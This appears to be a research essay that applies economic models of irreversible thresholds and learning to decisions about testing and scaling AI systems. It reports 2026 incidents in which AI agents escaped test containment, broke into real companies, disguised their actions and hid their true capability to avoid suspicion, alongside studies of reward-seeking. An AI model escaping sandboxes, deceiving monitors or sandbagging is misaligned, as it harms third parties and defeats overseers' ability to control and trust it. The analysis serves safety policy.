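Tests are also likely to become more dangerous, because they measure the same ability that causes accidents. If somebody leaves internet access open by mistake, a model that can't break into a real company does little damage, but a more capable model can break in. All the incidents described here date from 2026, although Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025. That is consistent with a rising hazard, but Anthropic also ran more kinds of test over time, which could also explain the timing.

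There is better evidence that more intense tests are more hazardous. In OpenAI's test, some agents tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning, and agents with very long reasoning were the main cause of the break-in.

If the hazard per run doubled with each generation of models, and a developer had run equal numbers of tests on five generations, a run on the sixth would be about five times as hazardous as the average earlier run. However, models can become less inclined to cause harm as they become more capable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Accidents could therefore become rarer but more damaging.

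### Faulty set-ups or failing containment

Many of the accidents had a simple cause that evaluators can remove. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the Anthropic and Meta cases came from configuration errors. Irregular, an outside company, ran the tests in both of those cases and in Google's, and it told Sabin that the Google case involved the same security issues. The three cases are therefore closer to one mistake that affected three developers than to several independent failures. Irregular has since fixed all the issues it knows of, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

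That explanation fits OpenAI's case much less well. OpenAI had tested its containment, but its models got past it by finding flaws nobody knew about. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked in Booth's report what to expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that the same gaps could let a more capable model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems.

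Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited the kind of systems nuclear plants use, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. On this view, the July break-in shows only that ordinary software isolation is weak, and developers have not yet tried the strongest containment available.

Khlaaf's point is a good reason to expect large improvements at first, but they may not last. Suppose better isolation makes accidents ten times less likely, but each more capable generation of models doubles the hazard. The growing hazard would cancel the improvement after a little more than three generations. Nobody has measured either number for AI. The most useful evidence would be whether models still escape environments that developers have isolated properly and monitor continuously.

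Better isolation also doesn't change how the models behave. An open connection let Anthropic's models reach real companies, but it doesn't explain why one of them carried on after recognising that its target was real.

### Whether the harm began in training

In August, Willison (2026), a software developer, suspected that OpenAI's accident had happened while the company was training a model rather than evaluating one. That would have explained why nobody was watching the agents closely and why they showed so little restraint, since developers often add safety behaviour late in training.

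According to OpenAI's later reports, the unauthorised communication and internet access began during training runs in May, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during evaluations in July. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which may have made the research model more likely to do so in the test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier training incidents, so this account of them relies on OpenAI's own reporting.

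The difference matters because skipping a test does not remove the hazard of training, which a developer can avoid only by not training. In the running example, the 95 per cent test was worth 3.1, so a hazard of 4 per cent would rule it out. But if 3 of those 4 points came from training that the developer would do anyway, the test itself would add only 1 point of hazard and still be worth 2.1. The other 3 points would count against the decision to scale.

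If a developer responded to such an accident by stopping only its tests, most of the danger would remain, and the developer would lose the information the tests provide. After July, OpenAI also paused some of its training. Developers need to contain and monitor training as carefully as testing, especially when the training includes cybersecurity tasks.

### Isolation and realism

A sealed test environment reduces the risk of harm but may also hide what a model would do outside it. Some of OpenAI's tasks required web browsing or additional software, so its controls "balanced security and utility", according to its technical report. Anthropic describes a separate case in which the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Fixing a faulty connection can't prevent that kind of accident, because the connection was an intended part of the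 test.

Simulations have a different weakness, which is that models may act differently when they recognize one. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their 30 per cent rate might overstate how often they would harm a real company. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing when its surroundings were real, so evaluators can't simply dismiss the result.

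Developers learned from the accidents. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. OpenAI concluded that the cyber abilities measured in practice environments also work on real systems. But the companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part, and developers can now apply most of these lessons in safer tests.

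More isolation can also make a test more accurate. ExploitGym measures what one agent can do alone, but OpenAI's agents were sharing discoveries and looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained actions that agents had successfully disguised. Keeping the agents apart would have made the test safer and more accurate.

Evaluators can reduce hazard in other ways without losing much information. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were off limits. With such an instruction, evaluators can still learn whether a model can break into the permitted target, but they learn less about whether it sets limits for itself.

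OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of its public product. But this setup could also keep evaluators from seeing abilities they want to measure. A monitor that acts only to stop the run when the model does something dangerous interferes less with the test. It has to work during the test and check the model's actions as well as its explanations. When Anthropic tried monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

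A developer can also run a sealed test first and use a realistic one only on systems that pass. Suppose the sealed test has no hazard and detects 95 per cent of dangerous systems, while the realistic test has a hazard of 5 per cent and detects 99 per cent. With the stakes of the running example, the realistic test alone is worth 7.1 minus an expected harm of 5, or 2.1. If the sealed test comes first, only one dangerous system in 20 reaches the realistic test, so the expected harm falls to 0.25. The two tests together are worth about 6.9, provided the realistic test raises no new false alarms.

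Running the sealed test first doesn't prevent harm from dangerous systems that recognise the test and behave well until they have a real connection.

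## How far to advance when the threshold's location is unknown

Better containment makes a test safer, but a developer still has to decide how much more capable to make the next system without knowing where the threshold is. Economists have studied the same decision for natural resources. *Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002) considers a coastal water reserve. Pumping more water brings more benefit until the water table falls below some unknown level and seawater gets in, perhaps ruining the reserve for good. The water table has not yet fallen that far.

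### When the next step is worth its risk

Suppose a developer has reached capability level x without harm and earns a benefit b(x) a year. Let F(x) be the probability, judged at the outset, that the threshold lies below x, and f(x) the corresponding density. Since no harm has occurred, the threshold must be above x. The chance that a small further step dx crosses it is λ(x)dx, where

λ(x) = f(x) / [1 − F(x)].

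Economists call λ the *hazard rate*. (It describes the danger of scaling further, not the test hazard.) Let L(x) be what the developer would lose each year by crossing. A small step adds b′(x)dx a year if it is safe and has an expected cost of λ(x)L(x)dx, so the developer should advance while

b′(x) > λ(x) × L(x)

and stop when the two sides are equal. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove a general version of this rule and credit the original result to a 1994 paper by Tsur and Zemel. It assumes that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises, and that harm follows at once when the threshold is crossed.

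For example, let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the yearly benefit equal the level reached. A developer who crosses loses that benefit and also suffers a yearly loss D for ever. The hazard rate is then 1/(1 − x) and the yearly loss from crossing is x + D. Another unit of capability adds 1 a year, so the developer stops when

1 = (x + D)/(1 − x), which gives x = (1 − D)/2.

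| Yearly loss after crossing, D | Best stopping point | Chance of crossing on the way | Expected yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 1 or more | 0 (no advance) | 0 | 0 |

A 50 per cent chance of ruin is reasonable in the top row because ruin there only puts the developer back where it started. Severe, irreversible harm belongs in the bottom row. In the running example the possible loss was 100 times the gain, and at D = 100 the developer should not take even the smallest step.

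The stopping point also depends on how wide a range of thresholds the developer considers possible. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the stopping point is (2 − D)/2. With D at 0.5, the developer should go to 0.75 instead of 0.25, and accept a 37.5 per cent chance of crossing. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, found the same effect in a model of global warming. As they widened the range of temperatures that might trigger an abrupt change, the best policy approached the one for a world with no such trigger. Knowing less about the threshold can therefore make advancing look better, so a developer who uses this rule has to defend its range as well as its estimate of the loss.

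With a narrower range, the possibility of a hidden threshold raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 per cent in Lemoine and Traeger's main cases. The later version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), finds that the effect on the tax grows over time and that the best policy lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

### Why survival is no reason to go further

Suppose D is 0.5 and the developer has reached the stopping point of 0.25 without harm. The average distance to the threshold has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.375, and the chance that another step of 0.1 crosses it has risen from 10 to 13 per cent. The absence of harm so far does not mean that the threshold is far away.

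The developer also took survival into account when it planned to stop at 0.25. That decision applied only if no harm had occurred by then, because harm would have left nothing to decide. Reaching 0.25 safely therefore gives the developer no new information that could change the decision.

This remains true if there may be no threshold at all. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no threshold, and that any threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After it reaches 0.5 safely, the probability that there is no threshold rises to 67 per cent. Yet the next step of 0.1 has a 6.7 per cent chance of crossing a threshold, compared with 5 per cent for the first step of that size. The possibility of no threshold does justify a more ambitious plan from the start (0.75 instead of 0.25 when D is 0.5).

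Small steps are no safer than one large step to the same point. If the developer goes straight from 0 to 0.5, it has a 50 per cent chance of not crossing the threshold. If it stops at 0.25 on the way, it has a 75 per cent chance of not crossing on the first step and, if it hasn't crossed, a 67 per cent chance of not crossing on the second, which multiply to the same 50 per cent. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) shows that this holds for any distribution of the threshold and any number of steps. Because splitting the step only delays the benefit, the best plan is either to advance once, immediately, or not to advance at all.

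In one of Diekert's examples, a planner uses a resource that may collapse. If no level of use is known to be safe, the planner should use 0.42. If 0.2 is known to be safe, the planner should increase use to 0.40, and if 0.39 is known to be safe, the planner should stay there. The more people can already do safely, the less they gain from taking a further risk and the more they stand to lose.

A developer may also have already passed the best stopping point, perhaps because it was less cautious earlier. If D is 0.5 and the developer has reached 0.4, it should not advance, but going back to 0.25 would give up benefits without reducing the risk, since 0.4 has turned out to be safe. Tsur and Zemel call the range of levels at which it is best to stay an *equilibrium interval*. Two developers with the same beliefs and the same stakes can therefore be right to stop at different levels. If the threshold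 lies above both levels, neither developer will learn how close it was.

Staying exactly at the edge of what has proved safe can be hard. When Lemoine and Traeger left out the delay between emissions and warming, the best policy held the temperature at its highest safe level for most of a century. With the delay included, warming continued after emissions fell, and holding the temperature steady was no longer worthwhile. AI has a similar delay, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. If better tools will later add 0.1 to a system's effective level, a developer whose best stopping point is 0.25 should stop training at 0.15.

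Staying put is safe only if the threshold is fixed. Tsur and Zemel also examine disasters that outside conditions can set off at any time, such as pollution spreading from a nearby source. In that case no level is completely safe, however long people have stayed at it. A 1 per cent risk each year adds up to 39 per cent over 50 years, and pulling back is worthwhile if it lowers that risk enough. An AI system in wide use is partly like this because new users and tools keep changing the conditions in which it has been harmless.

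### Warning signs and small steps

In the example so far, the developer gets no sign of the threshold before the harm occurs. Tsur and Zemel point out that if seawater seeps in gradually and people can monitor it, they can reduce pumping in time. Diekert leaves the effect of early warnings to later work, but extending the example shows how much they matter.

Suppose a warning sign appears whenever the system is within 0.1 of the threshold. A developer who advances by at most 0.1 at a time, tests after every step and stops at the first sign will never cross the threshold. With steps of 0.2, the developer will cross it without warning half the time, and with steps of 0.4, three-quarters of the time. In general, if the warning zone has width w and the steps have a larger size d, this happens a fraction (d − w)/d of the time. With such a sign, small steps are much safer than large ones, because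 each gives the developer a chance to see the sign and stop.

Some dangers may give no sign at all, however small the steps. Let m be the share of thresholds that arrive without a warning, and suppose that the other warnings come just before the threshold and the developer always obeys them. Only the unannounced thresholds can then do harm, so the developer multiplies the hazard rate by m and stops when

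1 = m(x + D)/(1 − x), which gives x = (1 − mD)/(1 + m).

| Thresholds without warning | Furthest level if no warning appears, D = 0.5 | Chance of crossing | Furthest level, D = 10 | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 4.6% | 0.48 | 2.4% |

Suppose the loss from crossing the threshold is half the benefit of reaching level 1 (D = 0.5). If warnings come before half of all thresholds instead of none, the chance of crossing does not fall, because the developer uses the extra protection to go twice as far. When the harm is severe, the reliability of the warnings determines whether the developer should advance at all. The developer should take the first step only if mD is less than 1, where m is the share of thresholds that come without warning. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the developer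 should take that step only if fewer than one threshold in 100 comes without warning.

SafeOpt advances in steps because the user can measure the safety margin at every setting, and that margin is in effect a warning sign. A forecast from smaller models could serve as the same kind of warning if it were accurate enough.

Small steps can also help when there is no warning before the threshold, if going further past it makes the harm worse. In the uniform example, a single step to 0.5 that crosses the threshold goes past it by 0.25 on average. With ten equal steps the average is 0.025, provided the developer notices the crossing at once and stops. Diekert finds that a gradual advance is worthwhile for this reason only if the damage grows steeply enough with the overshoot. That may be true of ordinary cyberattacks, where a slightly more capable model does slightly more damage, but it is less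 plausible for a harm that leaves nobody able to respond.

### When the harm comes late

Liski and Salanié drop the assumption that people find out immediately when they cross the threshold. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The ice cracks some time before it breaks, and a skater who turns back in between will be closer to the shore when the ice breaks. In their model, the planner does not see the crack. Harm arrives a random time after the planner crosses the threshold, and until then the planner cannot tell that they have crossed it.

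They call the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that no harm has yet appeared, the *legacy of the past*. After a single step with a chance F of crossing, and t years without harm, the legacy is

Fe⁻ᵃᵗ / (1 − F + Fe⁻ᵃᵗ),

where 1/a is the average delay in years. For a step with a 25 per cent chance of crossing, it falls like this:

| Time since the step, without harm | Average delay of 3 months | Average delay of 2 years |
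|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 6 months | 4.3% | 21% |
| 1 year | 0.6% | 17% |
| 2 years | 0.01% | 11% |
| 4 years | close to 0 | 4.3% |

The developer has to wait about three and a half times the average delay to bring the legacy down to 1 per cent. That is 10 or 11 months in the middle column and seven years in the last. A clean record is therefore weak evidence if it is short compared with the delay.

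The timing of past steps matters as well as their size. With an average delay of two years, a developer who advanced steadily to 0.25 over four years has a legacy of about 13 per cent on arrival. The legacy is 25 per cent for a developer who has just jumped there and 4.3 per cent for one who jumped there four years ago. Advancing slowly gives some of the harm time to appear, but it does not make crossing less likely.

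A delay between crossing the threshold and the resulting harm makes crossing less bad, because the developer discounts later harm and the benefits continue in the meantime. If the discount rate is 5 per cent a year and the average delay is two years, the stopping point for D = 0.5 moves from 0.25 to 0.29. The legacy separately affects how far to go, and whether it favours going further or stopping sooner depends on whether pulling back would reduce the harm.

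If pulling back would do little good, a higher legacy favours going further, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism. In one simulation of an epidemic that may overwhelm the health system, the planner lets infections reach 50 (on the model's scale) if it knows the collapse has not been triggered, and 110 if it knows the collapse has been triggered. If pulling back would help, a higher legacy favours caution. In a simulation that gives more weight to preventing deaths, the planner starts with a complete lockdown, relaxes it as time passes without a collapse, and lets infections return to their earlier level but no higher.

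They suggest that this could explain why Sweden had much looser Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway, although the countries had similar values and hospitals. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus was essentially impossible to contain. The explanation is speculative, but people can disagree about AI in the same way, with some thinking the decisive step still lies ahead and others thinking somebody has already taken it.

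The possibility that the threshold has already been crossed is a poor argument for scaling when the possible loss is large. Suppose a developer at level 0.5 thinks there is a 50% chance that it has crossed the threshold. With D = 10 and the same discounting and delay, the expected loss from a small further step is still about ten times the expected benefit, because there is a 50% chance that the catastrophe can still be avoided.

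The model gives stronger support for pausing and later resuming. A developer that has advanced quickly can withdraw its newest system, wait, and bring it back if nothing happens. In Liski and Salanié's simplest climate example, pulling back is worthwhile if the legacy multiplied by the damage avoided exceeds the cost. With a legacy of 25 per cent and little discounting, the damage avoided must be at least four times the cost. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies, so pulling back would achieve much less.

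Developers may also get unclear evidence about whether they have crossed the threshold. Tankov (2025) models this for climate policy and finds that the best response alternates between strong and weak restrictions as the perceived danger rises and falls. A developer who pauses after a bad test and resumes after better ones is not necessarily being inconsistent.

### Which assumptions fit AI

In the accidents of 2026, AI developers sometimes took months to discover what their models had done. This differs slightly from the delay in Liski and Salanié's model, because the harm had already happened, but it likewise makes a clean record weaker evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. If severe harm took three months on average to come to light, a developer who took a step with a 25 per cent chance of crossing the threshold and saw no harm for six months would still have a 4.3 per cent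 chance of having already crossed it when they scaled again.

Whether dangerous abilities give warning is more disputed. Some company safety policies rely on a "safety buffer", a gap between the first appearance of a milder ability and the arrival of the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this buffer can fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test, as when the steps in the example were wider than the warning zone. Or the two abilities may appear together because the same improvement produced both. More frequent testing solves the first problem but not the second.

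They show that warnings could fail, but not how often. The evidence so far is mixed. In cybersecurity, the number of steps a model completes in a simulated attack can serve as an early sign. But GPT-4 Turbo at first seemed poor at exploiting software flaws only because it lacked good tools, so its first score would have falsely reassured anyone who relied on it.

Warnings of bad behaviour have been just as uneven. OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but kept testing, while Anthropic's pre-release tests had not prepared it for how badly its models would behave. Signs that people explain away leave them as unprotected as signs that never appear, so m has to include both.

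Nobody has measured m, and a few accidents are not enough to estimate it. By the 3/r rule, a developer who wanted 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one danger in 100 comes without an effective warning would need about 300 independent cases, all with warnings that people acted on. Such a record is conceivable for limited harms, such as attacks on practice networks, and developers have good reason to advance in small steps in those cases and test after each one. But there are no cases to count for a harm that has never happened, so under the model the developer should not advance unless it has some other strong reason to trust its warnings.

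## Whether waiting teaches enough, or only going further does

The argument for waiting assumes that developers will learn more while they wait. In the worked example, where scaling had a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000, waiting was better if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of revealing whether scaling was safe. Anyone who thinks developers must build a more capable system to find out how it behaves will put that chance close to zero.

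Fisher and Hanemann call knowledge that people can get without taking the irreversible step *independent learning*, and knowledge that comes only from taking it *dependent learning*. Arrow and Fisher had assumed independent learning. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, examined dependent learning. They showed that if people can learn the consequences of developing land only by developing some of it, they should develop at least a small part now. The irreversibility effect can then reverse, because the prospect of learning favours developing some land over waiting.

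Attanasi and Montesano (2010) point out in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* that Freeman's version assumes developing any part of the land, however small, reveals everything. Under that assumption, the planner should either develop a tiny part and then decide about the rest, or develop everything at once, but should never leave the land untouched.

### A small step that reveals the truth

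Suppose the developer in the worked example can train a slightly larger model that reveals at once whether going all the way is safe. If the danger is real, this step has a chance h of setting off the harm itself. The plan is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × h × 1,000 = 95 − 50h.

If waiting is certain to reveal the truth, it is worth 85.5, so taking the step is better only when h is below 19 per cent. The developer can accept that much risk only because waiting loses 10 per cent of the value. If it lost 1 per cent, waiting would be worth 94.05, and the limit on h would fall to 1.9 per cent.

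In general, the step beats fully informative waiting when

h < c(1 − p)G / (pL),

where c is the share of the value that waiting removes, p the probability of danger, G the gain and L the loss. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the limits fall to 0.19 and 0.019 per cent.

Waiting may also reveal nothing, in which case the developer can still take the step a period later. This raises the acceptable risk:

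| Chance that waiting one period reveals the truth | Step now if h is below (waiting costs 10%) | Step now if h is below (waiting costs 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 35% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 68% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 17% |

All these figures assume that the step reveals the danger before the harm occurs, since merely surviving a step is no reason to continue.

### How far the developer must go to learn

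Fisher and Hanemann argue that two empirical questions determine how much dependent learning matters in practice: whether people can get the information only by developing, and how much development it takes.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish uncertainty that people resolve by developing a resource from uncertainty they can resolve by research. An oil company probably has to drill to learn whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast to be worth extracting, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a wild plant without building on its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann think the main uncertainty in most such decisions is about environmental costs, which people usually resolve by research. Graham-Tomasi (1993) adds in *Quasi-Option Value* that people often learn more by conserving a resource than by using it up, which strengthens the case for waiting.

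AI falls somewhere between the oil and the plant. Researchers can study many dangers in existing models, as biologists can study the plant before anyone builds. But a more capable model doesn't exist until someone trains it, so research on today's models is evidence about a different system. How useful that evidence is depends on how much the two systems have in common.

The second question can matter just as much. Suppose that a step covering a fraction x of the distance has a chance x of setting off the harm if the danger is real. If it causes no harm, it reveals the truth with probability r. If it reveals nothing, the developer goes the rest of the way. This plan is worth 95 − 50[x + (1 − x)(1 − r)], and the best step depends on how quickly r rises:

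| Chance of learning from the step | Best step | Value of the plan | Wait first if waiting has at least this chance of revealing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 for any step (Freeman's case) | As small as possible | Almost 95 | No chance is high enough |
| r = √x | 33% of the way | 64 | 23% |
| r = x | 50% of the way | 57.5 | 17% |
| r = x² | 67% of the way | 52 | 14% |

Only in Freeman's case does the developer give up almost nothing to get the information. In the other rows, the developer has to go so far to learn anything that waiting is better, even with only a modest chance of learning that way. Forecasts of performance on school mathematics from much smaller models resemble the top row, but nobody has shown that harmful behaviour is as easy to predict.

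### When a partial step is the cautious choice

Attanasi and Montesano let the planner learn in both ways at once. Waiting alone has a fixed chance of revealing the truth, and developing more land raises that chance. This sometimes leads the planner to preserve more land, although one might expect it to favour development.

For example, suppose that preserving the land is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and that the loss if it turns out badly is greater than the gain if it turns out well. Waiting has a 50 per cent chance of revealing which is true, and developing all the land would raise that to 100 per cent. By their formulas, the planner should preserve these shares for now:

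| Present cost of preserving, as a share of the possible gain | If only waiting can teach | If developing can teach too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 80% |
| 30% | 0 | 40% |

When preserving land costs little, the chance to learn by developing gives a planner who would have waited a reason to use up some of it. When preserving costs a lot, the same chance gives a planner who would have developed everything a reason to hold some back. *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2011) adds that this planner holds back more when research that doesn't use up the land is more likely to succeed.

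The effect of a partial step in AI therefore depends on what the developer would otherwise do. Training a smaller model first and studying it is safer than immediately training the largest model the company can afford, but less safe than waiting.

### A speed limit on technology

Regulators usually can't tell how much an AI company is learning, or whether it learns from scaling or from the passage of time. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works well anyway. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experimentation could give the best guarantee. They class that paper and a 2025 study of AI adoption by Joshua Gans as work on learning by doing, and a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Lensman as work on learning by waiting. Their new model combines both kinds of learning.

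In each period, a company chooses a level of technology, which can never fall. A higher level increases society's gain if the technology is good and its loss if the technology is bad. The company learns about the technology both by raising the level and as time passes. These two ways of learning can interact, because some side effects become visible only after a technology has operated at a certain scale for long enough.

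Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to take risks, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. Formally, the company's payoff is an increasing convex function of society's. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path the company might take.

An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far a company may advance the technology in each period, and the company pays nothing for advances below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as new information arrives.

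Their first theorem is that no other policy guarantees society a better result than the cap, however the company learns and however much extra risk it wants to take. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than follow its own plan, and the cap achieves the same result. If the company has private bad news, it may stop below the cap, which also benefits society. Suppose each step gains society 1 if the technology is good and loses 4 if it is bad, while the company bears only half the loss. In a single period, society should advance if the probability that the technology is bad is below 20 per cent, and the company will advance if it is below 33 per cent, so whenever the company chooses to stop, society would want it to stop too.

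The second theorem also assumes that there are finitely many technology levels. The adaptive speed limit is then the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Other policies with the same guarantee use the same cap but add payments or charges that vary below it. The regulator could later improve the result by evening those out, so companies would have reason to doubt that it would stick to the original policy.

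These theorems don't settle whether the regulator learns more from scaling or from waiting, because the regulator needs to know that before setting the cap. In the worked example, if waiting is certain to reveal the truth and no small step can, the cap should be zero for one period. If a small step reveals the truth at once with an h of 5 per cent, that step is worth 92.5, and the cap should allow it immediately.

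The model also fits a near-threshold system imperfectly. In the model, the loss from a bad technology grows smoothly with the level, so no small step suddenly causes a catastrophe. Because the cap applies to the level reached by each date, a company that has held back for several periods can also jump straight to the cap. That is reasonable if the company can stop as soon as it learns something bad on the way up, but an AI developer may not discover a problem until it has trained and tested the new system.

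### What a pause produces

Waiting can make a technology safer as well as better understood. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology may become good over time and is less likely to do so at higher levels. The benefit of pausing AI development would then depend on how quickly safety research produces protection.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a regulator would need to know about this. A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. The regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has at most 30.

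In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without better protection, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, this would take at least 17.2 months. If safety research were only half as productive, the same reduction would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan takes the scenario's figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

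Gan suggests doing only safety research at first, and then repeating the normal course of development. The developer's computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so starting a year late lets it keep to the normal pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

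When to pause is a separate question. Gan notes that safety research may be more productive later, and cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that today's models have already made this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If that continues, going further would make a later pause more useful, but that pause would not protect against dangers that come before it.

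### Evidence from older models

Some recent safety findings came from models that developers already had. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to satisfy its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, instead of its users or developers. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this because the same behavior usually satisfies all three.

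The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. This is how often they broke the promise:

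| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers discovered this without anyone having to build a more capable model. They needed saved versions of an older one, a new method and the developer's cooperation, all of which would be available during a pause. Anthropic's analysis of its models' reckless behaviour and AISI's work on token limits also used existing systems.

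But the o3 results also support the view that only going further teaches enough. The gap between the two copies was 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. Researchers who had only the early version might have concluded that the problem was minor. Højmark and colleagues expect future models to seek reward more strongly, and researchers can test that prediction only on those models.

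### Behaviour that appeared in newer models

Højmark and colleagues also collect reports about newer models. A model in Anthropic's Mythos series gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal signals found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned one.

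These reports don't show that weaker models lacked the same tendencies. Researchers may have looked harder at the newer models, or had better tools. A fair comparison would use the same test on old and new models, and a developer could test the older ones without scaling further.

Still, some behaviour can't be studied in weaker models because they lack the abilities it requires. OpenAI learned how its agents would use unknown software flaws only after the agents had found some. Methods developed on older models may also stop working. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a task in which the grader and the user wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test and did what the user wanted. The researchers had chosen to change models' beliefs through training partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the instructions as a test.

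Existing models are therefore good for studying how training produces a bad tendency and for developing ways to measure it. They are much less useful for finding the level of capability at which a new kind of behaviour begins. A developer should first do the research that needs no further scaling, because it carries little of the risk, and consider scaling further only for questions this research can't answer.

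### The 2023 call for a pause

In 2023, prominent people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. It argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the call seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling.

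Scaling taught people a great deal, but nobody knows how much they would have learned during a pause. The absence of harm is weak evidence that going ahead was the right choice. In the worked example, a developer who scaled immediately would see no harm 95 times out of 100, even when waiting was better. Someone who initially thought the risk was equally likely to be 1 or 10 per cent would, after a safe outcome, still give a 48 per cent chance that it was 10 per cent.

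Koh and Sanguanmoo's remark also appears in a version dated 2 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before anyone outside knew of the earlier break-ins by Claude and Gemini. None of these incidents caused severe, irreversible harm, but they make the record up to June less reassuring than it looked then.

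## Which signals make developers stop, and what rivals do to the decision

A developer with a near-threshold system has to decide which test results would make it stop. It can stop only if it finds evidence that the system is dangerous, or it can stop unless it can rule the danger out. The two rules agree when the evidence is clear but give opposite answers when it is unclear, as it is for a near-threshold system.

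### What each rule gets wrong

In the running example, one system in ten is dangerous, and going ahead gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't. Suppose the tests can end in three ways:

| Result of the tests | Dangerous systems | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | 60% | 1% |
| Inconclusive | 38% | 39% |
| Danger ruled out | 2% | 60% |

Stopping only on evidence of danger is a sensible rule for ordinary harms but a bad one for catastrophes. In this example, where the possible loss is 1,000, a developer who follows that rule goes ahead with 40 per cent of the dangerous systems, and the expected result is −31. A developer who stops unless the tests rule out danger goes ahead with only 2 per cent of them, and the expected result is 3.4, even though this rule also holds back 40 per cent of the safe systems. If the possible loss were 10, the first developer would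 do better, with an expected result of 8.5 against 5.4. The two rules give the same expected result when the loss is about nine times the gain.

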